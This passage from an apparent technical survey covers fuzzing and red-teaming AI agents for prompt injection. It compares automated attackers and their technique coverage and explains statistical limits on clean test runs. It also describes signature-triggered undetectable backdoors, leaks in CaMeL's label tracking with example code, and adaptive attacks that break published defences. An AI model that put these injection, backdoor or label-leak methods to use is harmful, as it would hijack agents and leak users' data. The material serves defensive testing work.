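They labelled every attacker's successful texts using three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5. Each call listed the sub-techniques in a text, with no information about who wrote it or what the writer intended, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. Among the sweep's first drafts that broke a scenario, only 78% showed the technique the generator had asked for, so a fuzzer that labelled texts by the requested technique would get about a fifth of them wrong.

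They also compared attackers at the same number of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. The comparison included three other automated attackers. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies collected beforehand, Climbing the Hill trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model improve injections for each target.

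| Attacker | Techniques in all successes | Average in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, seed only | 20 | 14.9 |

The sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from 9 techniques to 2.5. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successful attacks used a claim of authority.

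On IPI Arena the order reverses. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and the sweep 8.8. PIMiner's injections averaged 5.2 technique labels each and the sweep's 1.6, so packing more techniques into each text raised PIMiner's count. Eight successes are also too few to conclude much about either attacker.

The last precaution was to measure variety without the taxonomy, using the embedding distance between successful attacks after masking their goals. The sweep scored slightly higher than PIMiner with one encoder (0.47 against 0.45), but PIMiner scored higher with another. On the scenarios that the seed could not break, the sweep scored higher with both. The checks support the claim that AutoPI covers more of PIAtlas than its rivals do, but give weaker support to the claim that its attacks are more varied in general.

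Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, the sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios using nine techniques. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke five scenarios. The seed alone broke four using five techniques, so the generated injections probably added only two scenarios and four techniques.

Haiku may resist the other 25 techniques, or the generator, a Qwen model, may have written them badly. A developer needs to know what share of the techniques the test included in a usable form, which should be high, and what share succeeded, which should be low.

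### When attackers repeat themselves

Breadth also matters for training, because developers often retrain a model on the attacks that a test found. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from ASPIRE's, tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better training set. They attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of tasks, using PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both methods train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an injection works.

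The researchers then retrained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested it on 40 scenarios from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that neither copy had met: a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and two searches with about 250 attempts per scenario. The last row gives the result for whichever attack did best:

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Task pairs broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
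| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test scenarios in which the retrained model was hijacked | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker model. One reason, He and colleagues think, is that both attackers came to rely on a few strategies. Once an attacker model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by reusing that trick on every task.

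Both attackers have a mechanism to prevent this, but neither distinguishes one attack strategy from another. PISmith gives a bonus for less predictable wording, and *PISmith* explains that this bonus weakens as the success rate rises. RL-Hammer can reward low word overlap or high embedding distance, but its attacker model earned those rewards by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant text.

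PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out task details such as account numbers. A program condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of up to 32 strategies and merges entries that are nearly the same. Another language model grades how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, and the grade is converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

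```
strategy reward  =  success × (1 − how fully known strategies explain the attack)
```

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a failed attack gets no reward, however original it is. A paraphrase of a known attack gets almost no reward beyond the ordinary one for success. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It keeps the old entries, so the attacker model can't get extra reward by returning to an earlier trick, and it adds only attacks that the dictionary explained poorly.

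PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks, more than either rival. A model retrained on them in the same way was hijacked in 8 of the 40 scenarios, so retraining on a large collection is not harmful in itself.

The test is small enough that chance would produce a gap of at least eight scenarios about one time in ten, even if the models trained on the PISmith and RL-Hammer attacks were equally vulnerable. This estimate treats the two sets of results as independent. He and colleagues also tried a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four combinations, but the other gaps were only one or two scenarios (11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6 in PISmith's favour). The researchers chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't apply to AgentDojo as a whole.

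The explanation is less certain than the result, because nobody has compared the model's grades for strategies with human judgment, and the collections also differ in size and sampling. He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. Damianakis and Psounis cite further evidence from a separate experiment, in which training on attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

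There is at least enough evidence to distrust the number of attacks alone as a measure of coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends asking a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered and how often the hardened agent still finishes its work.

### Reducing 200 failures to a few causes

The email assistant's developers have 200 failing emails and want to know what to repair. They can first use the logs to group the emails by the rule each one broke and the component that should have stopped it. Suppose this gives 11 groups. Shrinking one email from each group suggests a cause. The developers then make one repair at a time and replay all 200 emails after each one. Emails that stop failing after the same repair probably had the same cause.

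| Repair | Emails that stop failing | Emails still failing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| The permission check reads every recipient, not only the first | 112 | 88 |
| The sanitiser cleans attachments as well as message bodies | 46 | 42 |
| The permission check refuses new forwarding rules during a summary | 23 | 19 |

An email can also stop failing by chance. For the permission check, the developers can avoid this by replaying each stored tool call once instead of rerunning the emails. The sanitiser repair changes what the model reads, so to test it they must run each email several times.

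The order of repairs affects the counts. Suppose 15 emails hid their text in an attachment and also put the attacker's address second in the list of recipients. These emails needed both gaps to succeed, so either repair would have stopped them, and the table lists them under whichever repair came first. If the developers had repaired the sanitiser first, that repair would have stopped 61 emails instead of 46. Testing each repair separately on the original code shows which emails both repairs stop.

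For the last 19 emails, the assistant's summary gave a false amount, but the assistant called no forbidden tool. No single line of code is at fault, so the developers have to group these emails by the technique that remains after shrinking. Suppose 14 claim the finance director's authority and five give false information without any instruction. PIPETTE's method of merging similar descriptions could group the emails automatically, but the number of groups would then depend on how similar two descriptions must be to be merged.

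Three faults in the code and two weaknesses in the model caused the 200 failures, but the developers should still count techniques across all 200 emails before discarding any. The 112 emails that exploited the recipient gap might use nine techniques, and the model will still propose those forwards after the gap is repaired. Keeping only one of these emails would lose the evidence about the other eight techniques. Keeping one email for each pairing of cause and technique makes the fixed suite longer but preserves that evidence.

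### Techniques missing from the list

Technique coverage is always a share of a list. AutoPI covered 31 of 34 techniques, or 91%. If attackers know ten more techniques that PIAtlas omits and the sweep never uses, the true share is 31 out of 44, or 70%, but the reported figure stays at 91% because the omitted techniques aren't counted.

The developers' table of choices has this problem. Its construction classes and encodings all fit into the first four classes of PIAtlas. For example, claimed authority is social engineering, and lookalike letters are obfuscation. Nothing in the table belongs to scenario framing or output coercion, so running all 1,440 combinations would still leave both classes untested.

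Researchers, companies, competition organisers and standards bodies all publish lists of attack types, and the lists differ a lot. Damianakis and Psounis examined 44. Of the 29 they compare in detail, only eight have a category for structural spoofing. MITRE's list has one, but OWASP's and the US standards institute NIST's do not. About three-quarters of the LLMail-Inject templates used structural spoofing.

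PIAtlas also has published rules for revising its list of classes. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, and it must not fit as a technique of an existing class. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents and have its own type of defence. Two classes merge if models turn out to treat their decisions as one. These rules prevent the list from filling up with duplicates but make it slow to change, because an attack that only one group knows about cannot become a class.

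Damianakis and Psounis sorted the 1,488 categories in the 44 lists and found none that needed a seventh class, which they offer as evidence that six are enough. Nearly half of those categories describe something other than how an attack is constructed, such as the attacker's goal. The check is useful but not very independent, because the same two people wrote the taxonomy and judged the fit, and all the lists draw on publicly known attacks.

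Their labelling rules count an attack that matches no other class as instruction manipulation, because every injection contains some instruction. A completely new construction could therefore be labelled as a plain command, the most familiar technique on the list. Annotators would be more likely to notice it if they had a "none of these" label.

PIAtlas deliberately excludes some things, including the attacker's goal and how the text reaches the model. It treats tricks like EchoLeak's reference-style image links as delivery, so a fuzzer that discovered them would gain no technique coverage. The developers should record fields, file types and link formats separately.

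A list that a program learns from attacks, like PIPETTE's dictionary, can grow without a committee adding entries, but it contains only what the attacker has already found. He and colleagues estimated how much was missing by measuring how well each dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60, which still left much of the separate set unexplained.

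The email assistant's developers could run a similar check by collecting attacks from a source that played no part in writing their list and counting how many fit no entry. If 12 of 100 don't fit, the list has gaps, but if all 100 fit, the check shows only that the list covers the attacks from that source. The developers should also state the version of the list with every coverage figure they publish, because adding techniques lowers the percentage even when neither the assistant nor the attacks have changed.

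## What a run without failures proves

Suppose the developers fix all five causes and run the fuzzer again, and none of its 3,000 new emails makes the assistant break a rule. This result puts an upper bound on how often the assistant is likely to fail on emails like the ones the generator produces. It gives much less information about whether someone looking for one email that works would find it.

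### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a run breaks a rule when the generator picks the email at random and the model samples its answer as usual. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p)  =  ln 0.05  =  −3.00
p  ≈  3 / n                      because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
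```

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and after 3,000 clean runs it gives a bound of 0.1%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding there is no risk. The 12 emails in the fixed suite would give a bound of 22% if they were random draws, but they are not.

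The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.1%, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead calculates how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. With 3,000 runs, the ratio falls to 0.22. A clean result is stronger evidence when the higher rate would make failures common. When comparing 1% with 0.5%, 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate more strongly than 520 prompts with one failure.

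The bound also covers only failures that the oracle can detect. If the oracle catches 90% of all failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. If it never checks the amounts in a summary, 3,000 clean runs are no evidence about falsified amounts.

Smaller bounds require more clean runs. To bound the rate at one in a million, the developers would need three million, which would take 104 days at three seconds each.

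### An attacker chooses the email

The bound applies to the generator's distribution of emails. Suppose the 3,000 emails were random picks from the 1,440 combinations, and one combination hijacks the assistant every time. The failure rate is then 1 in 1,440, or 0.07%, which is within the bound. The fuzzer would miss that combination in about 12% of campaigns. An attacker who finds it can use it in every email and succeed every time.

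```
rate in the test       =  average of p(x) over emails x from the generator   ≤  0.1%
rate for an attacker   =  as high as the largest p(x)                        ≤  100%
```

Let p(x) be the probability that email x causes a violation. A low average of p(x) over the generator's emails puts no useful limit on the attacker's success rate, because an email the generator rarely produces adds almost nothing to the average. It would limit that rate if the attacker's emails resembled the generator's. For example, if the average were at most 0.1% and the attacker were at most 100 times as likely as the generator to write any given email, the attacker's success rate could be at most 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. But nobody can guarantee such a ratio, because the attacker is free to write anything.

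Even an attacker who used the developers' own generator would have a good chance of success with enough attempts. If each email has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent emails works is 63%.

A better search makes a clean result more informative. Kaur's formula also works for whole campaigns. Suppose a campaign finds a violation in 90% of weak assistants and 10% of strong ones. One clean campaign then divides the odds that the assistant is weak rather than strong by nine, which is as much evidence as Kaur gets from about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign found violations equally often in both, a clean result would not help distinguish them. The developers can estimate the 90% figure by running the fuzzer on versions of the assistant with planted bugs, though the estimate may not hold for other kinds of weakness.

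### Correlated and adaptive inputs

The rule of three needs independent runs, and mutations of the same seed are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 emails are 100 rewrites of each of 30 seeds. If all the rewrites of a seed succeed or fail together, the developers have only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%. A standard correction from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

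```
effective number of runs  =  n / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )
```

Here m is the number of rewrites per seed, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two rewrites of the same seed. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide as much evidence as about 275 independent runs, and the bound is 1.1%. The developers can't estimate ρ from a campaign in which everything passed, so they would have to take it from an earlier one.

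Published results have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero failure counts that AI developers have reported. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counts tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and a Gemini report allows 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used as n in the rule of three. A reported 0% with no denominator is even weaker evidence, since it may be rounded.

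A fuzzer that uses feedback also breaks the assumption, because it chooses each email after seeing earlier results, so its distribution keeps changing. A clean campaign still limits the average failure probability of the 3,000 emails the fuzzer chose, again to about 0.1%, but it doesn't limit the failure probability of the next email, which the fuzzer may build from the most promising one so far.

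In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) use the term "adaptive bias" to describe how the chance of finding a specific error rises as a grey-box search goes on. They found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in a grey-box campaign. The email assistant's developers can avoid this problem by using feedback to look for failures, then freezing the generator and drawing a fresh random sample to calculate the bound.

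### Estimating what the search has not found

Counting 3,000 passes leaves out how the passes differed. Fuzzers usually record more than whether each test passed, and the rare events in that record help to estimate what remains unseen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input is an animal, and its species is some observable behaviour, such as the path the input takes through the program. If fuzzing keeps turning up behaviours that have been seen only once, many others probably remain undiscovered.

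The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number. With f₁ as the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs:

```
chance that the next input belongs to a new species  ≈  f₁ / n
```

We can see why by putting the n inputs in random order and looking at the last one. It is the first of its species exactly when that species occurs once in the whole sample, which happens with probability f₁/n.

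Böhme ran AFL, a grey-box fuzzer, on an image library for a week. He also used the Chao1 estimator, which puts the number of unseen species at about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 78% |
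| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

The program never crashed, and a crash would have counted as a new species. The next input is therefore no more likely to cause a crash than to produce a new species. Böhme argues that testing can in this sense show, with a certain likelihood, that bugs are absent. He adds that such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds.

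The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady, at about 6,400 from the 12-hour figures and about 5,200 from the 24-hour figures. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. "98% found" is therefore a rough guide to when to stop.

For the email assistant, a species could be a sequence of tool calls together with the oracle's verdict. If the developers draw 3,000 emails independently and see six species only once, the estimated chance that the next email produces a new one is about 0.2%. A coarse definition of species makes the estimate misleading. If the assistant produces only eight species and each occurs hundreds of times, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. But 3,000 runs would still miss a violation that occurs on one email in 3,000 about 37% of the time, so the developers need an upper bound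 as well as an estimate.

A fine definition causes the opposite error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with one rarely used section. The hundredth run is the first to enter that section, and it covers over a thousand new pieces of code. If each piece counts as a species, f₁ is 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. The paper's remedy is to count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives 3%. On real programs, this method cut the median error to a fifth. An email that leads to a new tool, a new transition and a new recipient should likewise count once.

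Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea to failures themselves. They calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. This bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if someone checks after every run and stops as soon as the number is low enough.

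Their method works like a bet against the claim that new kinds of failure have a probability of at least u. A simple version starts with a stake of 1:

```
run with no new kind of failure:   multiply the stake by 1 + u
run with a new kind of failure:    multiply the stake by u
reject the claim when the stake reaches 20
```

If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. With u at 0.1% and no failures, it reaches 20 after about 3,000 runs, which matches the rule of three. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points, which takes more runs when nothing fails but handles early failures. On recorded sessions of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound that doesn't allow repeated checking.

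The method assumes that test tasks are drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. An extension allows a different distribution if the tester knows how the two differ. Li and colleagues contrast this sampling with ordinary software testing, which usually aims to cover the inputs evenly. Sampling real mail makes sense for estimating how often an employee will meet a new kind of mistake, but it is a poor way to estimate what an attacker can do, because hostile mail is rare in the sample and attackers change their methods.

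### The rising cost of the next fault

Running a campaign for longer after it stops finding anything has diminishing returns. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two grey-box fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs twice as fast, but finding each additional bug in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed, so that number grows exponentially.

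They explain this with a simple model. If bug i has probability pᵢ per input, then:

```
expected number of bugs found in n inputs  =  sum over all bugs of  1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n
```

Bug i goes from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found as the number of tests, n, passes roughly 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that a single test triggers the bug. If the bugs have probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/2,000, 1/4,000 and so on, each doubling of n finds about one more bug.

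For the email assistant, suppose 3,000 emails find nothing and the first tenfold increase reveals two causes of failure. If the law holds, the later rows of this table follow:

| Emails | Time at three seconds each | Causes found in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.5 hours | 0 |
| 30,000 | 25 hours | 2 |
| 300,000 | 10 days | 4 |
| 3,000,000 | 104 days | 6 |

Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical case that seems to favour defenders. Google stops finding bugs on 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with twice the enlarged fleet would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month, which looks too low. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 15% of a hundredfold increase, so their law predicts 15% of five bugs, or 0.75. The chance of finding at least one would be closer to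 even. An attacker with 100 times the enlarged fleet would find about five.

The law depends on the bugs having very unequal probabilities. Böhme and Falk note that it fails if only one bug remains or if all are equally likely. They also simulated larger fleets by rescaling the times in their recorded campaigns, which assumes that machines share discoveries without overhead, so real fleets would do worse. All their data come from ordinary programs, so exponential growth in effort is only a plausible guess for prompt injection.

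The result of a run without failures applies only to the fuzzer that was used. One security researcher has argued that bugs don't have a fixed difficulty, because a better way of generating inputs can reduce the work of finding them by orders of magnitude. An attacker who thinks of a new way to construct injections could find a failure in a few attempts that the developers' fuzzer would need millions to find.

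### Extrapolating to larger budgets

Some researchers try to predict from a small test how many attacks would succeed with many more attempts. For a single scenario in which each attempt works with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. Across many scenarios with different values of p, it often falls much more slowly.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They repeatedly sent a harmful request with random changes such as shuffled letters and altered capitals. With 10,000 attempts per request, they broke GPT-4o on 89% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%. The success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts:

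```
−ln(attack success rate)  ≈  a × N^(−b)
```

The models are out of date and the attacks were jailbreaks, but the curve is still interesting. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If the share of scenarios with a success probability below x is proportional to xᵇ for small x, then the share that survives N attempts falls as N⁻ᵇ. The power law therefore depends on a particular distribution of scenarios that are very hard but never impossible.

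Suppose 80% of the email assistant's scenarios survive 10 attempts, 40% survive 100 and 20% survive 1,000. If the power law continues to hold, 10% will survive 10,000. But if no wording can succeed in 15% of the scenarios, for instance because the permission check blocks every route, at least 15% will survive any number of attempts. It is hard to tell the two cases apart using data from only the first 1,000 attempts.

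A run without failures has no successful attacks from which to draw such a curve. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by using the model's own probabilities to estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when the chance is far too small to show up in a few samples. They then use the largest estimates from a small set of prompts to forecast the largest value in a set up to 1,000 times bigger.

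Their forecast assumes that −ln of the largest probability falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose it halves with every tenfold increase, which means taking the square root of the probability each time:

| Emails sampled | Highest probability that one email hijacks the assistant |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 18% |

The first thousand emails would almost certainly produce no failures, even though the millionth could be a practical attack. The method needs access to token probabilities and a short target behaviour whose probability it can calculate. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false when an attacker optimises a prompt, and that the extreme tail has the same shape as the part of the tail in the sample.

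The attempts may also build on one another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) concludes that a record without failures can put a limit on the risk of a longer campaign only with a model of how much each failure sets it back. For an attacker, the setback depends on whether a failed attempt means starting again. An attacker who can see partial success and build on it needs far fewer attempts than one who must get every part right at once.

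### Free text and planted triggers

Running every possible email would remove the need for statistics. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, allows this many messages of 50 tokens:

```
100,000^50  =  (10^5)^50  =  10^250
```

There are about 10²⁵⁰ possible messages. A billion runs a second since the beginning of the universe would cover about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ were readable English, there would still be 10⁵⁰ readable messages. The rule of three depends only on the number of runs, so it holds for a domain of any size, but this domain is too large to prove a universal property by trying every message.

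*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a hidden trigger can be impossible to find even with a clever search. The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The model's supplier adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input. If there is one, the model gives the output the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

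A tester without the key can find an input that exposes the difference only by forging a signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, which would fit into 31 of the 50 tokens. The proof assumes that somebody planted the trigger deliberately, that forging signatures is infeasible, and that the tester has realistic computing time and sees only inputs and outputs. The results concern classifiers, although the signature check would also work in other programs. For some restricted kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a tester can miss a backdoor even when able to see the model's weights.

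Ordinary weaknesses, such as the assistant's response to claims of authority, are not protected by a secret key. Fuzzers find them regularly because similar emails tend to have similar effects. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how many ordinary weaknesses a search will miss, but it does refute the claim that a long enough black-box test can certify any model. If the developers download a model from a stranger, they need some assurance about where it came from and a permission check that holds whatever the model outputs.

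### Where exhaustive checking is possible

Some parts of the ordinary code around the model have a small set of possible inputs. Suppose the permission check handles ten kinds of user task and sorts recipients into three groups and attachments into three groups. That makes 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 cases for the forward tool, and a test can run all of them in under a second.

Passing all 90 cases is a proof only if the code depends only on the inputs that those cases vary. If the check reads only the first recipient, all 90 cases still pass because each has a single recipient. Allowing lists of up to three recipients gives 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 possible lists instead of 3, which raises the total to 1,170 cases, some of which expose the fault.

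Bounded enumeration tries every input up to a certain size. At a millisecond each, the sanitiser could process every one of Unicode's roughly 150,000 characters individually in two and a half minutes. All pairs of characters would take about 260 days, so the developers could limit the test to pairs that involve markup or characters that normalisation changes. The approval process has five operations (drafting, approving, editing, cancelling and sending), which form 488,280 sequences of up to eight steps. A test could run them all in about eight minutes and would be certain to include the four-step fault in which someone changes the recipient after approval, but it would miss a fault that needs nine steps.

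For longer messages, we can reason about the code instead of testing every possible message. If the sanitiser's last step replaces every "<", its output contains no "<", however long the message is. A test can then check that the deployed code performs that step last.

Covering arrays are useful when the full set of combinations is affordable for code but expensive with a model. In the 1,440-combination table, the 30 pairs of construction class and encoding each need their own email, so covering every pair takes at least 30 emails. Thirty are also enough:

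```python
# order: class, encoding, field, goal, position, each numbered from 0
# a number past the end of a list becomes 0
for a in range(5):
    for b in range(5):
        test(a, b, (a + b) % 5, (a + 2*b) % 5, (a + 3*b) % 5)
for b in range(5):
    test(5, b, b, b, b)             # the sixth construction class
```

The first loop makes 25 emails and the second makes five. Together they contain all 191 pairs of values from different rows of the table. If a fault in the sanitiser appears whenever an email combines lookalike letters with an attachment, one of these emails will expose it.

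A covering array ensures that the test includes every pair of values, but the test may still miss a fault that depends on three. Class, encoding and field alone form 120 triples, and 30 emails can cover at most a quarter of them. The test also only samples the model's response to each pair, because that response varies with the wording and from run to run.

### Guarantees by design: CaMeL and FIDES

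Another way to deal with 10²⁵⁰ possible emails is to design the pipeline so that certain failures can't happen whatever the email contains. The label-based defences CaMeL and FIDES attempt this. As Garby and colleagues describe them, both divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data but has no tools and can return only values. The system labels those values and blocks them from sensitive tools when its policy requires it.

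Suppose the employee asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice to the accountant. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program to do this, using only the request. A hostile email can't add a step that creates a forwarding rule, because the privileged model never receives the email. If the quarantined model returns an address from the email, that address is labeled untrusted, so the forward tool can reject it.

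FIDES supports these claims with a noninterference theorem, which applies to one fixed way of running an agent, whatever tools the agent has. CaMeL lets the privileged model write arbitrary programs in a restricted language but, unlike LLMbda, has no comparable theorem. CaMeL's creators call formalisation a crucial direction for further work.

These guarantees don't cover several failures. The quarantined model can still return the wrong amount from a false invoice, so the employee may read a falsified summary even though every tool call was permitted. As with LLMbda, a user can ask the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker controls. The guarantees also depend on correct labels and policies. If the developers label a shared folder as trusted, the system will treat an attacker's file in it as trusted.

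Strict policies also block useful work. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that the system completed. FIDES offers an exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, on the grounds that they can have only limited influence, but one "yes" may be enough to approve a payment. The FIDES evaluation left this exception off.

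Some decisions also depend on what a text means, so they can't be made from labels. FlowSeal, the privacy defence that Shim and colleagues built, uses ordinary code to check every attempt to write or share data, but it uses a language model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a protected record. That judgement is difficult. In one of their own attacks, the attacker asks an agent to clean up a list of true and invented facts about a person, and the entries that the agent refuses to delete reveal which are true. FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% across its tests, but Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so these results are not evidence that FlowSeal resists it.

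Implementations can also fall short of their designs. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL. The first, mentioned earlier, uses a branch that doesn't run. This version of their example reveals whether a salary is above 100,000:

```python
high = True
flag = True
if salary > 100_000:
    flag = False              # flag becomes secret
if flag:
    high = False
if high:
    send(colleague, "yes")
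```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it. If the salary is high, the first branch sets `flag` to false, and CaMeL marks `flag` as secret. The second branch then doesn't run, so `high` stays true and public, and the program sends the message. If the salary is low, the first branch doesn't run and `flag` stays public, so the second branch sets `high` to false without CaMeL marking it as secret, and the program sends nothing. CaMeL treats the last condition as public in both cases, but the colleague can tell whether the salary is high from whether a message arrives.

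The second leak is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. When the policy blocks a program, an ordinary Python loop tries again. Whether the policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, and the loop carries no label, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about the secret. Twenty answers are enough to identify any whole-number salary below a million.

Property-based tests are suited to finding both faults. For the first, a test could generate short programs from assignments and conditions, run each with two different salaries, and check that the colleague receives the same messages both times. Hriţcu and colleagues tested their abstract machines in the same way, and bounded enumeration could cover programs this short. For the second, the test has to run the retry loop as well as the interpreter, and compare everything that leaves the system over several attempts. The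 developers should also plant a marked value in every data source and check that it still has its label when it reaches each tool.

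## Fuzzers compared with adaptive attackers

A campaign of 3,000 emails that finds no failures is stronger evidence of security if the fuzzer would have found most of the weaknesses a determined person could. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the target's behaviour or its known defence. A fuzzer that uses feedback also responds to the target's behaviour, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a fuzzer seldom uses information about how the defence works, and it usually has a smaller budget and a fixed list of goals.

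### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction optimised to block jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, such as MELON's masked second run.

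The papers that introduced these defences mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Their tests replayed stored attacks or used general attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used four methods instead:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internals to choose each token. They tried it only on RPO and consider such attacks unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model. For each test case it gets 32 sessions of five tries, with the target's output and a score after each try. It also receives the part of the defence's paper that explains the method.
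- An evolutionary search keeps a pool of injections and has Gemini-2.5 Pro write new versions, using earlier attempts and feedback on them. It has up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

The evolutionary search is effectively a fuzzer, with a pool of candidates, a mutator and feedback. For the feedback, another model scores how close each attempt came to succeeding, from 1 to 10. The search differs from PROMPTFUZZ and AgentVigil mainly in this richer feedback and in the much stronger model that writes the attacks.

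The next table shows the share of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which each attack succeeded. The stored attack is AgentDojo's own template, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The second column shows the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Stored attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
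|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
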